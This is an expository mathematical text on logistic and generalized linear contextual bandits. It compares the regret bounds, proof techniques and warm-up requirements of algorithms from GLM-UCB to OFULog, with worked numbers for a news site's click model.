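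Regret(T) is of order Lκ × d√T log T.

The 2010 theorem has (log T)^(3/2) instead of log T because the sharper inequality for N(Z) appeared a year later. *Variance-Sensitive Confidence Intervals for Parametric and Offline Bandits* (Faury, 2021) combines the two to get the bound above.

The constants are large. For clicks with ten features, S = 3 and a 1% failure probability, the improved bound is about 1.9 million lost clicks for a million readers, and it falls below T only once T exceeds about 4.7 million. With the constants printed in the 2010 theorem, T must exceed about a trillion, even if the first ten feature vectors are perpendicular and of length 1.

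Because κ appears in the algorithm's bonus as well as in the proof, the algorithm explores that much in practice too. At one click per thousand showings, κ is about 1,000 and ρ is about 2,800. The bonus of an article with its own feature then stays above 1, the highest possible click probability, until the site has shown the article 7.8 million times. Until then, the algorithm chooses mostly by the bonus and hardly uses the clicks.

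Filippi and colleagues also prove a bound for a fixed set of actions in which the best expected reward exceeds every other by at least Δ. The linear argument, which sums squared regrets, also works here. The bound is of order κ²d²/Δ, multiplied by L² and logarithms of T. The factor κ appears squared because the argument squares the bonus, which contains κ. In the example with ten features and a million readers, this bound would improve on the √T bound only if Δ exceeded 1.9, which is impossible for click probabilities.

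### Why the bonus is on the reward

In a linear bandit, searching the ellipsoid and adding a bonus choose the same arm. Filippi and colleagues preferred the bonus because the region of plausible weights in a generalized linear model may have a more complicated shape than an ellipsoid.

Suppose a site has shown an article with a constant feature N = 100 times, the observed click rate is Y = 10%, and β is 0.8. The weights consistent with the data are those with √N |g(θ) − Y| ≤ β, which here means a click probability within 0.08 of the observed rate. This interval, from 2% to 18%, is symmetric around the estimate, but the corresponding scores run from −3.9 to −1.5 around an estimate of −2.2, extending more than twice as far down as up.

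Since μ is increasing, maximizing μ(xᵀθ) over a convex region is the same problem as maximizing xᵀθ, as Filippi and colleagues note, so the search was not the obstacle. Faury writes out an ellipsoid from their proof, which places θ* within distance 2κβ of θ̃ in the V-norm. But this ellipsoid is very large. In the example, with S = 5 and no projection, it stretches from −14 to 10, which includes every allowed weight.

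### UCB-GLM puts the bonus on the score

Because μ is increasing, ranking actions by score is enough. The UCB-GLM algorithm of Li and colleagues therefore plays the action with the highest

xᵀθ̂ + α w(x),

where θ̂ is the plain maximum likelihood estimate and α is of order κ√(d log T). It has no projection.

This can lead to a different choice. For example, with the logistic link and α = 4, a score error of 4w(x) changes the reward by at most a quarter of that, or w(x), so the matching bonus on the reward has ρ = 1.

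| Action | Estimated score | Width | Score plus 4 × width | Click probability at that score | Predicted reward plus 1 × width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | −3 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

UCB-GLM plays A, while adding a bonus to the predicted reward favours B. Given the uncertainty in its score, B's click probability is at most 0.35, but the reward bonus is calculated with the link's steepest slope, L = ¼, although the link is much flatter near a score of −3. Applying the link to the upper limit on the score never gives a higher value than adding L times the score bonus to the predicted reward.

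UCB-GLM starts with τ rounds of random actions, where τ is of order d + log(1/δ). Li and colleagues assume that contexts are independent draws from one distribution and that the features of a random action vary in all d dimensions. The random phase then makes the smallest eigenvalue of V at least 1 with high probability. For noise with light-tail constant R, their theorem bounds the regret, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, by

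τ + 2LκR × d log(T/(dδ)) √T.

This regret bound is again of order κd√T. It improves on the 2010 theorem by a factor of √(log T), and it uses a local κ, which covers only weights within distance 1 of θ*. If ‖θ*‖ is 1 and the site has set S = 5 to be cautious, the logistic κ falls from 150 to about 10. But the local κ depends on the unknown θ*, so a site can't compute the theorem's α and has to tune it.

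Kveton, Zaheer and colleagues (2019), in *Randomized Exploration in Generalized Linear Bandits*, found a gap in the proof. The local κ applies only if θ̂ stays within distance 1 of θ*. Li and colleagues proved that θ̂ stays this close when the learner collects data without looking at past rewards, but after the first τ rounds the learner uses past rewards to choose actions.

Kveton and colleagues, who needed the same fact for a randomized algorithm, repaired the argument with a longer initial phase. The distance between θ̂ and θ* is at most about κβ divided by the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of V, so that eigenvalue has to reach about κ²β². With ten features, κ = 22 and a million rounds, their condition requires an eigenvalue of about 17,500. The ten eigenvalues add up to at most the number of rounds, so the initial phase takes at least 175,000 rounds. The phase grows only logarithmically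 with T, so the √T rate still holds, but a site would show random articles in more than a sixth of the million rounds. Li and colleagues suggest that a penalty could replace the random phase, but a small penalty makes V invertible without keeping θ̂ close to θ*.

### A smaller bonus, without a proof

Filippi and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that the bonus from their theorem performed poorly at moderate sample sizes, even with the linear link. They replaced it with one based on large-sample statistics.

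Suppose the actions are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and the rewards follow a logistic, Poisson or similar model. For large samples, θ̂ is then approximately normal around θ*, with covariance H⁻¹, where

H = sum of μ′(xᵀθ*) x xᵀ.

The predicted reward of an action x has a standard error of about μ′(xᵀθ*) √(xᵀH⁻¹x). Since H is at least V/κ in every direction, this is at most L√κ w(x). The bound in the proof has a factor of Lκ instead of L√κ.

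The difference comes from the noise. In these models, the variance of a reward equals the slope of the link at its score; for a click with probability p, both are p(1 − p). Where the link is flat, rewards give little information about the score, but they are also less noisy. The finite-sample proof treats the noise as equally large everywhere, which introduces the second factor of √κ.

On this basis, Filippi and colleagues used ρ = L√(2κ log t) in round t. This formula comes from their corrected copy; the version in the conference proceedings has √(2Lκ log t), which is twice as large for the logistic link. For clicks with ten features, S = 3 and a million rounds, the three values of ρ compare as follows.

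| Where ρ comes from | ρ |
|---|---|
| Theorem of 2010 | about 11,000 |
| Same proof with the sharper inequality for N(Z) | about 63 |
| Large-sample argument | about 6 |

Almost all of the difference between 63 and 6 comes from √κ, which is 4.7 here, and the factor of 2 for the projection. The large-sample formula has no d because it applies to one action at a time, not all directions at once. The difference would therefore be larger with more features.

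This argument is not a proof, because a bandit algorithm doesn't draw its actions independently and a normal approximation holds only in the limit. Filippi and colleagues could therefore only conjecture that a bonus smaller by a factor of about √κ is enough. In 2020, Faury and colleagues confirmed this for the logistic link, using a slightly modified GLM-UCB with regret of order d√(κT).

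## Does having few actions lower the regret?

Having few actions lowers the regret in theory. A news site with K = 20 articles in its pool has to estimate 20 scores per round, not the weights in every direction. If K is much smaller than 2ᵈ, the regret can be of order √(dT log K), up to logarithms of T, instead of d√T. Li and colleagues cite a lower bound of order √(dT) for linear bandits with K actions, so the worst-case regret can't be of lower order than that. However, the proofs of the smaller regret bound require data gathered independently of the rewards, and a lot of it if the link is nonlinear.

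### One interval per action

In the linear proof, one factor of √d comes from the radius β, because the confidence ellipsoid bounds the error in all directions at once, including those in which no article points.

For a single action x, the error in the estimated score is xᵀV⁻¹Z plus the bias. The first term is a weighted sum of the noise in past rewards. If the learner had fixed its past actions before any reward arrived, the weights would be constants whose squares add up to at most w(x)². Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sums of independent noise, would then bound the absolute value of the sum by R w(x) √(2 log(2/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound does not contain d. Covering K actions in T rounds takes KT such bounds, so δ becomes δ/(KT), and K enters only through a logarithm.

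In the click model with S = 1, λ = 1, δ = 0.01 and a million rounds, the ellipsoid's radius is 6.6 for ten features and 43 for a thousand. For 20 separate intervals, the corresponding factor is 4.3 in both cases, so having few actions helps mainly when there are many features. The advantage disappears once log K is comparable to d, because some action is then likely to point in the direction where the ellipsoid bound is tight.

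The other factor of √d, from the sum of the widths, remains.

### Layers that keep the rewards independent

A bandit learner uses past rewards to choose its actions, so the weights in the sum depend on those rewards. Auer (2002), in *Using Confidence Bounds for Exploitation-Exploration Trade-Offs*, handled this dependence for linear rewards, which lowered the regret from order T^(3/4) to √T. SupCB-GLM, the version by Li and colleagues for generalized linear models, has about log₂ T layers, or 19 for a million rounds, each with its own data and estimate.

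In every round the algorithm starts in layer 1 with all K actions. In layer s it computes, from that layer's data only, an estimated score and an interval half-width α w(x) for each remaining action. Then it applies one of three rules:

- If some half-width exceeds 2⁻ˢ, play that action and add the round to layer s.
- If every half-width is at most 1/√T, play the action with the highest estimated score and add the round to no layer.
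- Otherwise, drop every action whose estimated score is more than 2 × 2⁻ˢ below the highest, and take the rest to layer s + 1.

Suppose three articles have estimated scores of 1.4, 0.9 and 0.1 in layer 1, with half-widths below 0.5. The third score is more than 1 below the best, so the algorithm drops that article. In layer 2 the half-width threshold is 0.25, so if the second article has a half-width of 0.4 there, the algorithm shows it and stores the result in layer 2.

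The half-widths depend on features, not rewards, so whether a round joins layer s depends on the rewards in earlier layers, which determined the surviving actions, but not on the rewards already in layer s. Given the features, the rewards within a layer are therefore independent. This also requires that contexts don't depend on past rewards, an assumption the ellipsoid doesn't need. If readers who liked a story come back more often, for example, later contexts carry information about earlier clicks and the argument fails.

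As long as all intervals are correct, the best action is never dropped. Any action that reaches layer s has a score within 8 × 2⁻ˢ of the best, so playing it adds at most 8L × 2⁻ˢ to the regret, where L is the largest slope of the link. If the algorithm plays it by the first rule, its half-width α w(x) exceeds 2⁻ˢ, so the added regret is at most 8Lα w(x). The elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of the widths w(x) in each layer, and summing over the layers adds another factor of about √(log T).

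The layers cannot share data, and the algorithm does not use data from the rounds in which it plays the action with the highest estimate. Jun, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model and Applications to Bandits*, call this a major obstacle to practical algorithms. Li and colleagues proved that UCB-GLM, which uses all its data, also achieves the √(dT) rate for small K under an extra condition, which holds, for instance, when the smallest eigenvalue of V grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They left open whether UCB-GLM achieves this rate without the condition.

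### The normal approximation with finite data

For a linear link, independent data are enough. For other links, Z = G(θ̂ − θ*) as before, but the slopes in G depend on θ̂ and so on the noise. Li and colleagues write G as H + E, where H, the matrix from the large-sample argument with its slopes taken at θ*, depends only on the features. Then

xᵀ(θ̂ − θ*) = xᵀH⁻¹Z − xᵀH⁻¹E(H + E)⁻¹Z.

The first term is a weighted sum of noise with constant weights, so its bound has no d. The second term comes from the curvature of the link. Its weights do depend on the noise, so the proof has to use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and d comes back. If M bounds the second derivative of μ, the second term is at most

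32MR²κ³ (d + log(1/δ)) / √λ_min × w(x),

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of V. With enough data in every direction, this term is no larger than the first. The theorem requires

λ_min ≥ 512 M²R²κ⁴ (d² + log(1/δ)),

and concludes that, for any one x, the error in the score is at most 3Rκ √(log(1/δ)) w(x) with probability at least 1 − 3δ. The linear link has M = 0, so the condition disappears. The result is a finite-sample version of the normal approximation that Filippi and colleagues used for their smaller bonus, although it has κ where they had √κ.

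For the logistic link with κ = 150, R = ½, M = ¼ and ten features, λ_min has to reach about 4 × 10¹¹, which takes at least four trillion rounds. (The logistic second derivative never exceeds 0.097, so M = ¼ is generous, but the smaller value only reduces the requirement by a factor of about seven.)

SupCB-GLM chooses actions at random in the first √(dT) rounds to collect these data. Like the random phase of UCB-GLM, this works only if the contexts are diverse, meaning that the smallest eigenvalue of the average of x xᵀ over a random context and a random action is at least some σ₀² > 0. Since features have length at most 1, σ₀² is at most 1/d. Even when σ₀² = 1/d, √(dT) random rounds meet the condition only if T is at least about 4 × 10²⁴ (for K = 20 and δ = 0.01, as in the examples below).

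### Shorter warm-ups

Jun and colleagues reduced this requirement for the logistic link. Their bound for one action x, again with data gathered independently of the rewards, is

|xᵀ(θ̂ − θ*)| ≤ 3.5 √(xᵀH⁻¹x) × √(log(2(2 + n)/δ)),

where n is the number of distinct feature vectors in the data. It replaces κ w(x) with the standard error from large-sample theory, because the proof uses the actual variance of each click instead of one limit for all of them.

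The proof also handles the curvature term differently. Let D be the largest error in the score of any action already played. For the logistic link, an error of D in a score changes the slope by a factor of at most eᴰ, so the curvature term is small whenever D is small. Applying the error bound to the played actions gives an inequality with D on both sides, which can be solved for D if xᵀH⁻¹x is at most 1/(d + log(6(2 + n)/δ)) for every played x. A smallest eigenvalue of at least κ(d + log(6(2 + n)/δ)) guarantees this. With κ = 150, ten features and a million distinct vectors, the required eigenvalue is about 4,500, almost 100 million times smaller than before.

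They also found a gap in the proof for SupCB-GLM, an algorithm that lets all layers use the rewards from the random rounds. Those rewards help determine which actions survive layer 1, and therefore which rounds enter layer 2. Layer 2's estimate then uses the same rewards, so its data are not independent. Their algorithm, SupLogistic, divides the random rounds among the layers. It sets aside one more share for computing the half-widths, which in this algorithm depend on estimated slopes and therefore on rewards. The leading term of its regret bound is √(dT log K), without κ, but the bound still requires diverse contexts.

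The layers are unnecessary if the set of actions is the same in every round. HOMER, from Mason, Jun and Jain's *An Experimental Design Approach for Regret Minimization in Logistic Bandits*, works in phases. Before each phase, it sets how often to play each remaining action so that the largest uncertainty in the predicted rewards is small. After the phase, it fits the model and drops actions that are clearly worse. The plan uses only rewards from earlier phases, so the data within a phase are independent. The regret is of order √(dT log K) times the square root of the link's slope at the best action's score, plus a warm-up term of order κd².

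The same work shows how to shorten the warm-up by choosing informative actions. Suppose there is one feature, x can be any number from −1 to 1, and θ* = 8. An action with x = 1 has a click probability of 99.97%, so nearly every trial gives the same result. An action with x = 0.3 has a score of 2.4 and a click probability of 92%, and one trial of it adds about 20 times as much to H as a trial with x = 1. With the best choice of x, the number of trials grows like θ*² instead of exponentially in θ*.

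The learner doesn't know θ* in advance, so the warm-up method WAR tries actions until the data show whether their rewards vary enough, discards those whose rewards vary too little, and plans the remaining trials with cautious estimates of the slopes. Mason and colleagues tested it on 20 random actions in three dimensions, with five repetitions for each length of θ*. The table gives the average number of trials needed to meet the warm-up condition.

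| Length of θ* | Assuming the worst slopes | WAR | Knowing θ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,377 | 6,536 | 4,970 |
| 4 | 49,794 | 19,701 | 11,720 |
| 8 | 2,623,477 | 122,405 | 50,258 |

They prove how many trials WAR's search takes only for one feature, so the savings in higher dimensions rest on simulations like this one.

The factor d² in the warm-up may be unavoidable with maximum likelihood, because the logistic estimate is biased. Suppose the actions are the d coordinate vectors, each played N times, and all weights equal a nonzero c. Each estimated weight then has a bias of order 1/(Nμ′), where μ′ is the slope at c. For an action with entries ±1/√d whose signs match the biases, these biases add up to √d/(Nμ′), while the standard error is only 1/√(Nμ′). The bias is smaller than the standard error only if Nμ′ is at least d, which takes at least d²/μ′ plays in total. Linear regression without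 a penalty has no such bias and takes only about d plays. Mason and colleagues conjecture that a bias-corrected estimate could reduce d² to d^(4/3).

### Doing without diverse contexts

The diversity condition is easy to violate. If a site uses a constant feature, an indicator for sports stories and an indicator for all other stories, the two indicators always add up to the constant. The features then span only two of three dimensions, and V's smallest eigenvalue stays at zero however long the site plays at random. The missing direction doesn't affect any article's score, so the decision problem is no harder.

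Bae and Lee (2026), in *Logistic Bandits with Õ(√(dT)) Regret without Context Diversity Assumptions*, remove the assumption with an algorithm called SupSplitLog. It keeps the layers but splits each layer's data into a pilot set and an estimation set. The pilot set gives a rough estimate θ̄ by penalized maximum likelihood. The estimation set then corrects it once:

θ̂ = θ̄ + A⁻¹ × (sum of (reward − μ(xᵀθ̄)) x − λθ̄), where A = λI + sum of μ′(xᵀθ̄) x xᵀ.

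Both sums run over the estimation set. This is one step of Newton's method, which replaces μ with its tangent at the current weights and solves the resulting linear equation. Suppose the only feature is a constant, the pilot weight is −2 (a click probability of 11.9%), and 10 of 100 readers in the estimation set click. If we ignore λ, the step moves the weight to −2.18, and the exact solution is −2.20.

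Stopping after one step makes the error easier to analyse. The matrix A depends on the pilot rewards and the features, but not on the rewards in the estimation set. The noise in those rewards therefore enters θ̂ with constant weights, and its bound has no factor of d. A full maximum likelihood fit would make the slopes depend on those rewards again.

The slopes at θ̄ and θ* differ, which leaves a remainder. If r is the largest error of θ̄ in the score of any action in the estimation set, the remainder is proportional to r(eʳ − 1), which is roughly r² when r is small. So the pilot estimate can be crude, and an ellipsoid bound is good enough for it despite its extra √d.

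The rule for splitting the data keeps r small. When a layer stores a new round, the algorithm computes the width of the chosen action from the pilot set alone. The round joins the pilot set if the squared width exceeds a threshold, and the estimation set otherwise, so the pilot data already cover the direction of every action in the estimation set. The algorithm never explores directions that don't occur, and the elliptical potential lemma bounds the size of the pilot set.

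The resulting regret is of order κ√(dT) + κ^2.5 d^2.5, up to logarithms. The last column of the next table gives the approximate number of rounds after which each regret bound applies and is smaller than T, for ten features, 20 actions, κ = 150 and δ = 0.01. The figures for the two algorithms that need diverse contexts are for the best case, σ₀² = 1/d.

| Algorithm | Regret, up to logarithms | Diverse contexts | Rounds needed |
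|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-UCB, sharper inequality | κd√T | not needed | 4 × 10⁸ |
| SupCB-GLM | κ√(dT) + κ⁸d⁵ | needed | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| SupLogistic | √(dT) + κ²d³ + d⁵ | needed | 2 × 10¹² |
| SupSplitLog | κ√(dT) + κ^2.5 d^2.5 | not needed | 4 × 10¹³ |

The κ⁸ follows Bae and Lee's comparison. The 2017 theorem gives the minimum T as order κ⁴d³, but the √(dT) random rounds must produce an eigenvalue of order κ⁴d², and solving for T squares the κ⁴ to give κ⁸.

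With ten features, the older bound that does not depend on the number of actions becomes useful thousands of times sooner than any of the layered ones. The layered bounds save a factor of √10 in the leading term, which is too little to offset their warm-up. SupSplitLog drops an assumption that SupLogistic needs, but its leading term is larger by a factor of κ, so it does not give a smaller bound for small d. Bae and Lee list both the κ and the d^2.5 as open problems.

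A refined version of SupSplitLog sets its thresholds from the data, and its regret bound has log(det V/(κλ)ᵈ) in place of d. This can be much smaller than d if the features lie near a low-dimensional subspace, and it stays meaningful when the number of features is very large, as in kernel and neural models.

Bae and Lee simulated this version for 2,000 rounds with five actions and up to 100 features, repeating each run ten times. It had the lowest regret when the features were concentrated in two or ten dimensions, but a randomized competitor did about as well when the features filled the whole space. The comparison favours SupSplitLog because SupCB-GLM and SupLogistic had a separate warm-up of √(dT) rounds for each layer. With 20 features and ten layers, these warm-ups take up all 2,000 rounds. In the two-dimensional setting, no feature vector was longer than 0.05 and ‖θ*‖ was at most 1,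 so any two click probabilities differed by at most 0.025 and even the worst policy could lose at most 50 clicks.

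## How much does the curvature of the link function cost?

For the logistic link, curvature increases regret much less than the factor κ in GLM-UCB's bound κd√T suggests. Between 2020 and 2021, researchers reduced the leading term of the regret bound by three factors of about √κ, first to d√(κT), then to d√T, and finally to d√(T/κ*). Here κ* is the value of 1/μ′ at the best action's score, so the regret is lower when the link is flat near the best action. The remaining penalty for curvature is a term that grows only logarithmically with T and whose size depends on the set of actions.

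### Where the old proof loses

The logistic slope shrinks like e^(−|z|) at scores z far from zero, so κ grows like eˢ. A site that raises S from 5 to 7 as a precaution raises κ from 150 to about 1,100. κ can be large even when S is chosen carefully, because it is at least e^|xᵀθ*| for every available action x, as Faury and colleagues point out. It is therefore large whenever readers almost never or almost always click on one of the articles.

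Suppose the only feature is a constant, and a site has shown an article N times with a true score of −5, which is a click probability of 0.67%. The standard error of the observed click rate is √(p(1 − p)/N), or 0.08/√N. The argument behind κd√T uses a noise standard deviation of ½. Multiplying by κ = 150 gives an error in the score, and multiplying that by the steepest slope, L = ¼, gives an error in the click probability of 18.8/√N, which is 230 times too large.

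The factor κ is correct here, since the link is that flat at a score of −5. But the proof also uses ½ for the standard deviation of the noise and ¼ for the slope, when at that score they are 1/√κ and 1/κ. It combines the flattest slope with the steepest one, although no single score has both. Together the two mistakes inflate the error by κ^(3/2)/8, which accounts for the three factors of √κ.

### Weighting each observation by its variance

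Faury and colleagues dealt with the noise first. They replaced the self-normalized inequality of the linear proof with one that uses the actual variance of each click. Inequalities of this kind go by the name of Sergei Bernstein, who used variances to bound sums of independent noise. Let

H = λI + sum of μ′(xᵀθ*) x xᵀ,

so that each round counts in proportion to its variance, and let Z again be the sum of η x. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds in all rounds:

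√(ZᵀH⁻¹Z) ≤ √λ/2 + (2/√λ) × (log(1/δ) + ½ log(det H/λᵈ) + d log 2).

The proof again follows gamblers, one for each vector u, whose expected fortunes are at most 1. Each round now multiplies a gambler's fortune by exp(uᵀx η − μ′(uᵀx)²). For any number a between −1 and 1, eᵃ is at most 1 + a + a². Since η has mean zero and variance μ′, taking a = uᵀx η shows that the expected value of exp(uᵀx η) is at most 1 + μ′(uᵀx)², which is at most exp(μ′(uᵀx)²).

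This step needs |uᵀx η| ≤ 1, so the proof can only average over vectors u of length at most 1. The resulting bound contains the log-determinant divided by √λ, whereas the linear proof has the square root of the log-determinant. Setting λ = d log T balances the terms and gives a bound of order √(d log T), with no factor of κ.

For ten features, a million rounds and δ = 0.01, λ is 138 and the bound is about 12. Converting the older inequality to the same matrix H multiplies its bound by √κ, which gives about 32 for κ = 150 and 61 for κ = 1,000. However, the larger λ increases the bias that the penalty adds to the estimate. This bias can reach √λ S, which is 59 for S = 5, so the radius γ of the resulting confidence set is about 71.

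### Comparing slopes at different scores

The matrix H contains slopes at the unknown θ*, while the mean value argument produces a matrix G with slopes at scores between xᵀθ̃ and xᵀθ*. The GLM-UCB proof replaces every slope with 1/κ, so it doesn't need to compare G with H. Faury and colleagues compare them using self-concordance, the property that |μ″| is at most a constant M times μ′. For the logistic link, μ″ = μ′(1 − 2μ), so M = 1.

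Self-concordance means that the logarithm of the slope changes by at most M for each unit of score. Slopes at two scores a distance D apart therefore differ by a factor of at most e^(MD). For example, the logistic function has M = 1, and its slope is 0.0067 at a score of −5 and 0.0177 at −4, a ratio of 2.66, just under e. Bounding μ″ and 1/μ′ separately over all scores up to S would give an M of order eˢ instead.

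For the matrix G, the comparison is even better than e^D, because G contains averages of slopes over the whole interval between two scores. Such an average is at least the slope at either end divided by 1 + D. All scores lie between −S and S, so D is at most 2S, and

G ⪰ H/(1 + 2S).

With S = 5, this loses a factor of 11, whereas replacing every slope with the minimum slope can lose a factor of 38, the ratio of the steepest slope to the flattest.

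The mean value argument then goes through as before. Let θ̃ be the allowed parameter whose predicted totals are closest to the observed ones, with distances now measured by H(θ)⁻¹, and let D now stand for g(θ̃) − g(θ*). Then

|xᵀ(θ̃ − θ*)| ≤ √(xᵀG⁻¹x) × √(DᵀG⁻¹D) ≤ √κ w(x) × 2√(1 + 2S) γ.

GLM-UCB's proof had √κ in both factors, but now it appears only in the factor that converts G into the design matrix V. Multiplying by L gives the bonus of the Logistic-UCB-1 algorithm, whose regret is of order d√(κT), as Filippi and colleagues had conjectured.

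The saving is certain only for large κ. With S = 5 and the numbers above, the new bonus is about 1,400 w(x), while GLM-UCB's bonus, computed with the sharper noise inequality, is a little over 400 w(x). The factors γ and √(1 + 2S) outweigh the saved √κ until κ reaches roughly 8,000.

### Moving κ out of the leading term

The remaining √κ comes from treating the new action as if it were on the steepest part of the link while the past actions were on the flattest. A second-order expansion avoids this. If the estimated score of x is off by Δ, the predicted reward is off by μ′(xᵀθ)Δ plus a remainder of order Δ². Bounding Δ in two different ways gives

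error ≤ (2 + 4S) γ × μ′(xᵀθ) √(xᵀH⁻¹x) + (1 + 2S) κγ² × w(x)².

The part without κ contains the slope μ′ at x itself. Playing x adds μ′x xᵀ to H, so applying the elliptical potential lemma to the vectors √μ′ x bounds the sum of μ′xᵀH⁻¹x over all rounds by order d log T. Cauchy–Schwarz then bounds this part, up to logarithms, by order d√(sum of μ′), which is at most order d√T because no slope exceeds ¼. The part with κ contains the squared widths, so the lemma bounds their sum by order d log T directly, without Cauchy–Schwarz. Since γ² is also of order d log T, this part adds κd² up to logarithms.

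Using this bound in an algorithm takes more work because H has to be computed at an estimate that changes from round to round. A later estimate could make an old action's slope much smaller, which would undo past progress. Logistic-UCB-2 prevents this by recording, for every past action, the largest score (in absolute value) that its confidence set allowed at the time. All later estimates must stay within these limits, so each slope has a permanent lower bound.

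The algorithm's regret is of order d√T + κd². With κ = √T, this bound still grows like √T, while the bound for GLM-UCB grows in proportion to T and is useless. The algorithm is hard to run because it needs a non-convex projection with one extra constraint per past round. Its bonus also contains κ explicitly. For S = 5, ten features and a million rounds, the κ term for an article with its own feature stays above 1, the highest possible click probability, until the site has shown that article about 8 million times.

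### Why a flat link near the best action lowers regret

*Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes, 2021) returns to OFUL's form of optimism. Its algorithm, OFULog, searches the confidence set for the weights θ and action x with the highest score xᵀθ, then plays x, without adding a bonus. The algorithm doesn't need to evaluate slopes at a changing estimate, so the proof can take all slopes at θ*.

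Suppose the learner plays an action with true score s while the best action has score s*. Expanding the link around s gives

regret of the round = μ′(s)(s* − s) + remainder.

Because of optimism, s* is at most xᵀθ, the score that the algorithm found in its search. The gap s* − s is therefore at most xᵀ(θ − θ*), which is at most 2(1 + 2S) γ √(xᵀH⁻¹x). Adding up the terms with μ′(s), as for Logistic-UCB-2, gives order

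d√(sum of μ′(s) over all rounds).

Bounding every slope by ¼ would give d√T again. But a learner with low regret mostly plays actions that are nearly as good as the best one, so most of the slopes should be close to 1/κ*. Self-concordance makes this precise. If the played action has click probability p and the best has q, their slopes differ by

|p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)| = |p − q| × |1 − p − q| ≤ |p − q|,

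which is the regret of the round. The sum of the slopes is therefore at most T/κ* + Regret(T), and, leaving the remainder aside,

Regret(T) ≤ order of d√(T/κ* + Regret(T)).

The two terms under the root are T/κ* and the regret itself. If T/κ* is larger, the regret is of order d√(T/κ*). If the regret is larger, it is at most of order d². Abeille and colleagues call d√(T/κ*) the permanent term, because it dominates in the long run, and they call the rest the transitory term.

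Flatness helps even though flat parts of the link make the weights hard to learn. After N showings of an article, the standard error of its score is about √(κ*/N). The slope that converts a score error into a reward error is 1/κ*, so the error in the click probability is about 1/√(κ*N). After 10,000 showings of an article with a click probability of 99.3%, its score is uncertain by 0.12 and its click probability by 0.0008. For an article at 50%, the uncertainties are 0.02 and 0.005. Regret depends only on click probabilities, so the learner can tolerate the larger error in the score.

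The same argument holds for low click rates, which are more common. If the best article has a small click probability p, then 1/κ* is about p and the permanent term is d√(pT). The best policy collects pT clicks on average, and no policy can lose more than that. Ignoring constants, the bound therefore becomes informative once pT exceeds d². With ten features and one click per thousand readers, this takes 100,000 readers.

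The theorem assumes the same set of actions in every round. For changing contexts, Zhang and colleagues proved a bound that replaces T/κ* with the sum of the slopes at each round's best action.

### The transitory term

The remainder in the expansion matters only when it is positive. The logistic curve bends downward at positive scores, so if both s and s* are positive, the first term overestimates the regret and we can drop the remainder. If s is slightly negative, the remainder is at most about μ′(s)(s* − s)², and these bounds sum to order d² over all rounds. This leaves the actions that Abeille and colleagues call detrimental arms. If the best score is positive, these are the actions with scores of −1 or less, whose click probability is at most 27%. Otherwise, they are the actions at which the slope is at most half the slope at the best action. Detrimental arms have a much lower expected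 reward than the best action, and each trial provides little information because the reward is usually 0.

The transitory term is at most of order κd², as for Logistic-UCB-2, but it is also at most of order d² plus the number of times the learner plays a detrimental arm. If there are only K detrimental arms, this number is of order dK, with no factor of κ. For example, if the best score is positive, each play of a detrimental arm adds at least 0.2 to the regret, so OFULog stops playing the arm once it can estimate the arm's reward to within about 0.2, which does not require an accurate estimate of the score. With ten features and 20 detrimental articles, d² + dK is 300, compared with 15,000 for κd² at κ = 150.

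The hard case is a very large set of actions, nearly all of them bad. Suppose almost every reader would click on one article in a large catalogue and hardly anyone would click on any other. When a reader doesn't click on an article, the learner finds out little about most of the others, so it has to search the catalogue. Dong, Ma and Van Roy (2019) proved that if κ can be arbitrarily large compared with T, then for some action sets no algorithm has regret that grows more slowly than T. The bound d√T + κd² is consistent with this result because it exceeds T in such cases.

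Between these extremes, the correct size of the transitory term is unknown. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (Kim, Lee and Yun, 2026) lists the optimal order of the κd² term as an open problem.

They also describe a case with only two actions where κ greatly increases the regret of their own algorithm. One action has a click probability of ½, the other has a score of −S, and an adversary can change rewards by a total of C. The bad action gets a click only about once in κ showings, so by deleting C clicks the adversary can hide all of that action's clicks for about κC rounds. With S = 5 and C = 10, that is about 1,500 rounds. During this time, the estimate of the bad action's score falls far down the flat part of the link, where each further non-click adds almost nothing to H. The algorithm's confidence set then shrinks so slowly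 that it keeps including weights under which the bad action is better, so the algorithm keeps playing it. Its regret is of order κC, and whether another algorithm could avoid the factor κ is an open question.

### No algorithm can improve on the permanent term

A lower bound that depends on κ* has to be local. It needs several instances, because a policy that always plays the best action for a single instance has no regret there. But if the instances include every θ*, the worst case has κ* = 4, so the bound doesn't show how large regret must be when the link is flat. Abeille and colleagues therefore take an arbitrary θ* and consider only parameters within a small distance of it. If the action set is the unit sphere and T is at least d²κ*, every policy has regret of at least order d√(T/κ*) on at least one of these instances.

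With these actions, the best one points in the same direction as θ*. Playing an action at a small distance r from it adds regret of about r²/κ*, ignoring factors that depend on the length of θ*. A policy with low regret when the parameter is θ* must therefore stay close to the best action, so it collects little information about the d − 1 directions perpendicular to θ*.

Now suppose we shift θ* by +ε or −ε in each of these directions. The policy can learn a sign only by playing actions that deviate in that direction, and a round with deviation r provides information of order ε²r²/κ*. If the total regret is of order d√(T/κ*), the squared deviations add up to order d√(κ*T), or √(κ*T) per direction. The total information about each sign is then of order ε²√(T/κ*), which is too little to determine the sign if ε² is a small multiple of √(κ*/T).

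A policy that gets a constant fraction of the signs wrong plays actions whose squared distance from the new best action is of order dε². This costs dε²/κ* per round, and over T rounds

T × d√(κ*/T)/κ* = d√(T/κ*).

The condition T ≥ d²κ* keeps the total change to θ* small, so the slope at the best action stays about the same. For d = 10 and κ* = 150, it requires at least 15,000 rounds.

### The bounds compared

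Abeille and colleagues prove that OFULog has regret of order d√(T/κ*) + d² when the action set is the unit ball. The table below leaves out constants and logarithms and assumes d = 10 features, T = 1,000,000 rounds and a θ* of length S = 5, which makes κ and κ* both about 150.

| Algorithm | Leading term | Value | Additional term | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-UCB | κd√T | 1,500,000 | none | |
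| Logistic-UCB-1 | d√(κT) | 123,000 | none | |
| Logistic-UCB-2 | d√T | 10,000 | κd² | 15,000 |
| OFULog | d√(T/κ*) | 800 | d² | 100 |

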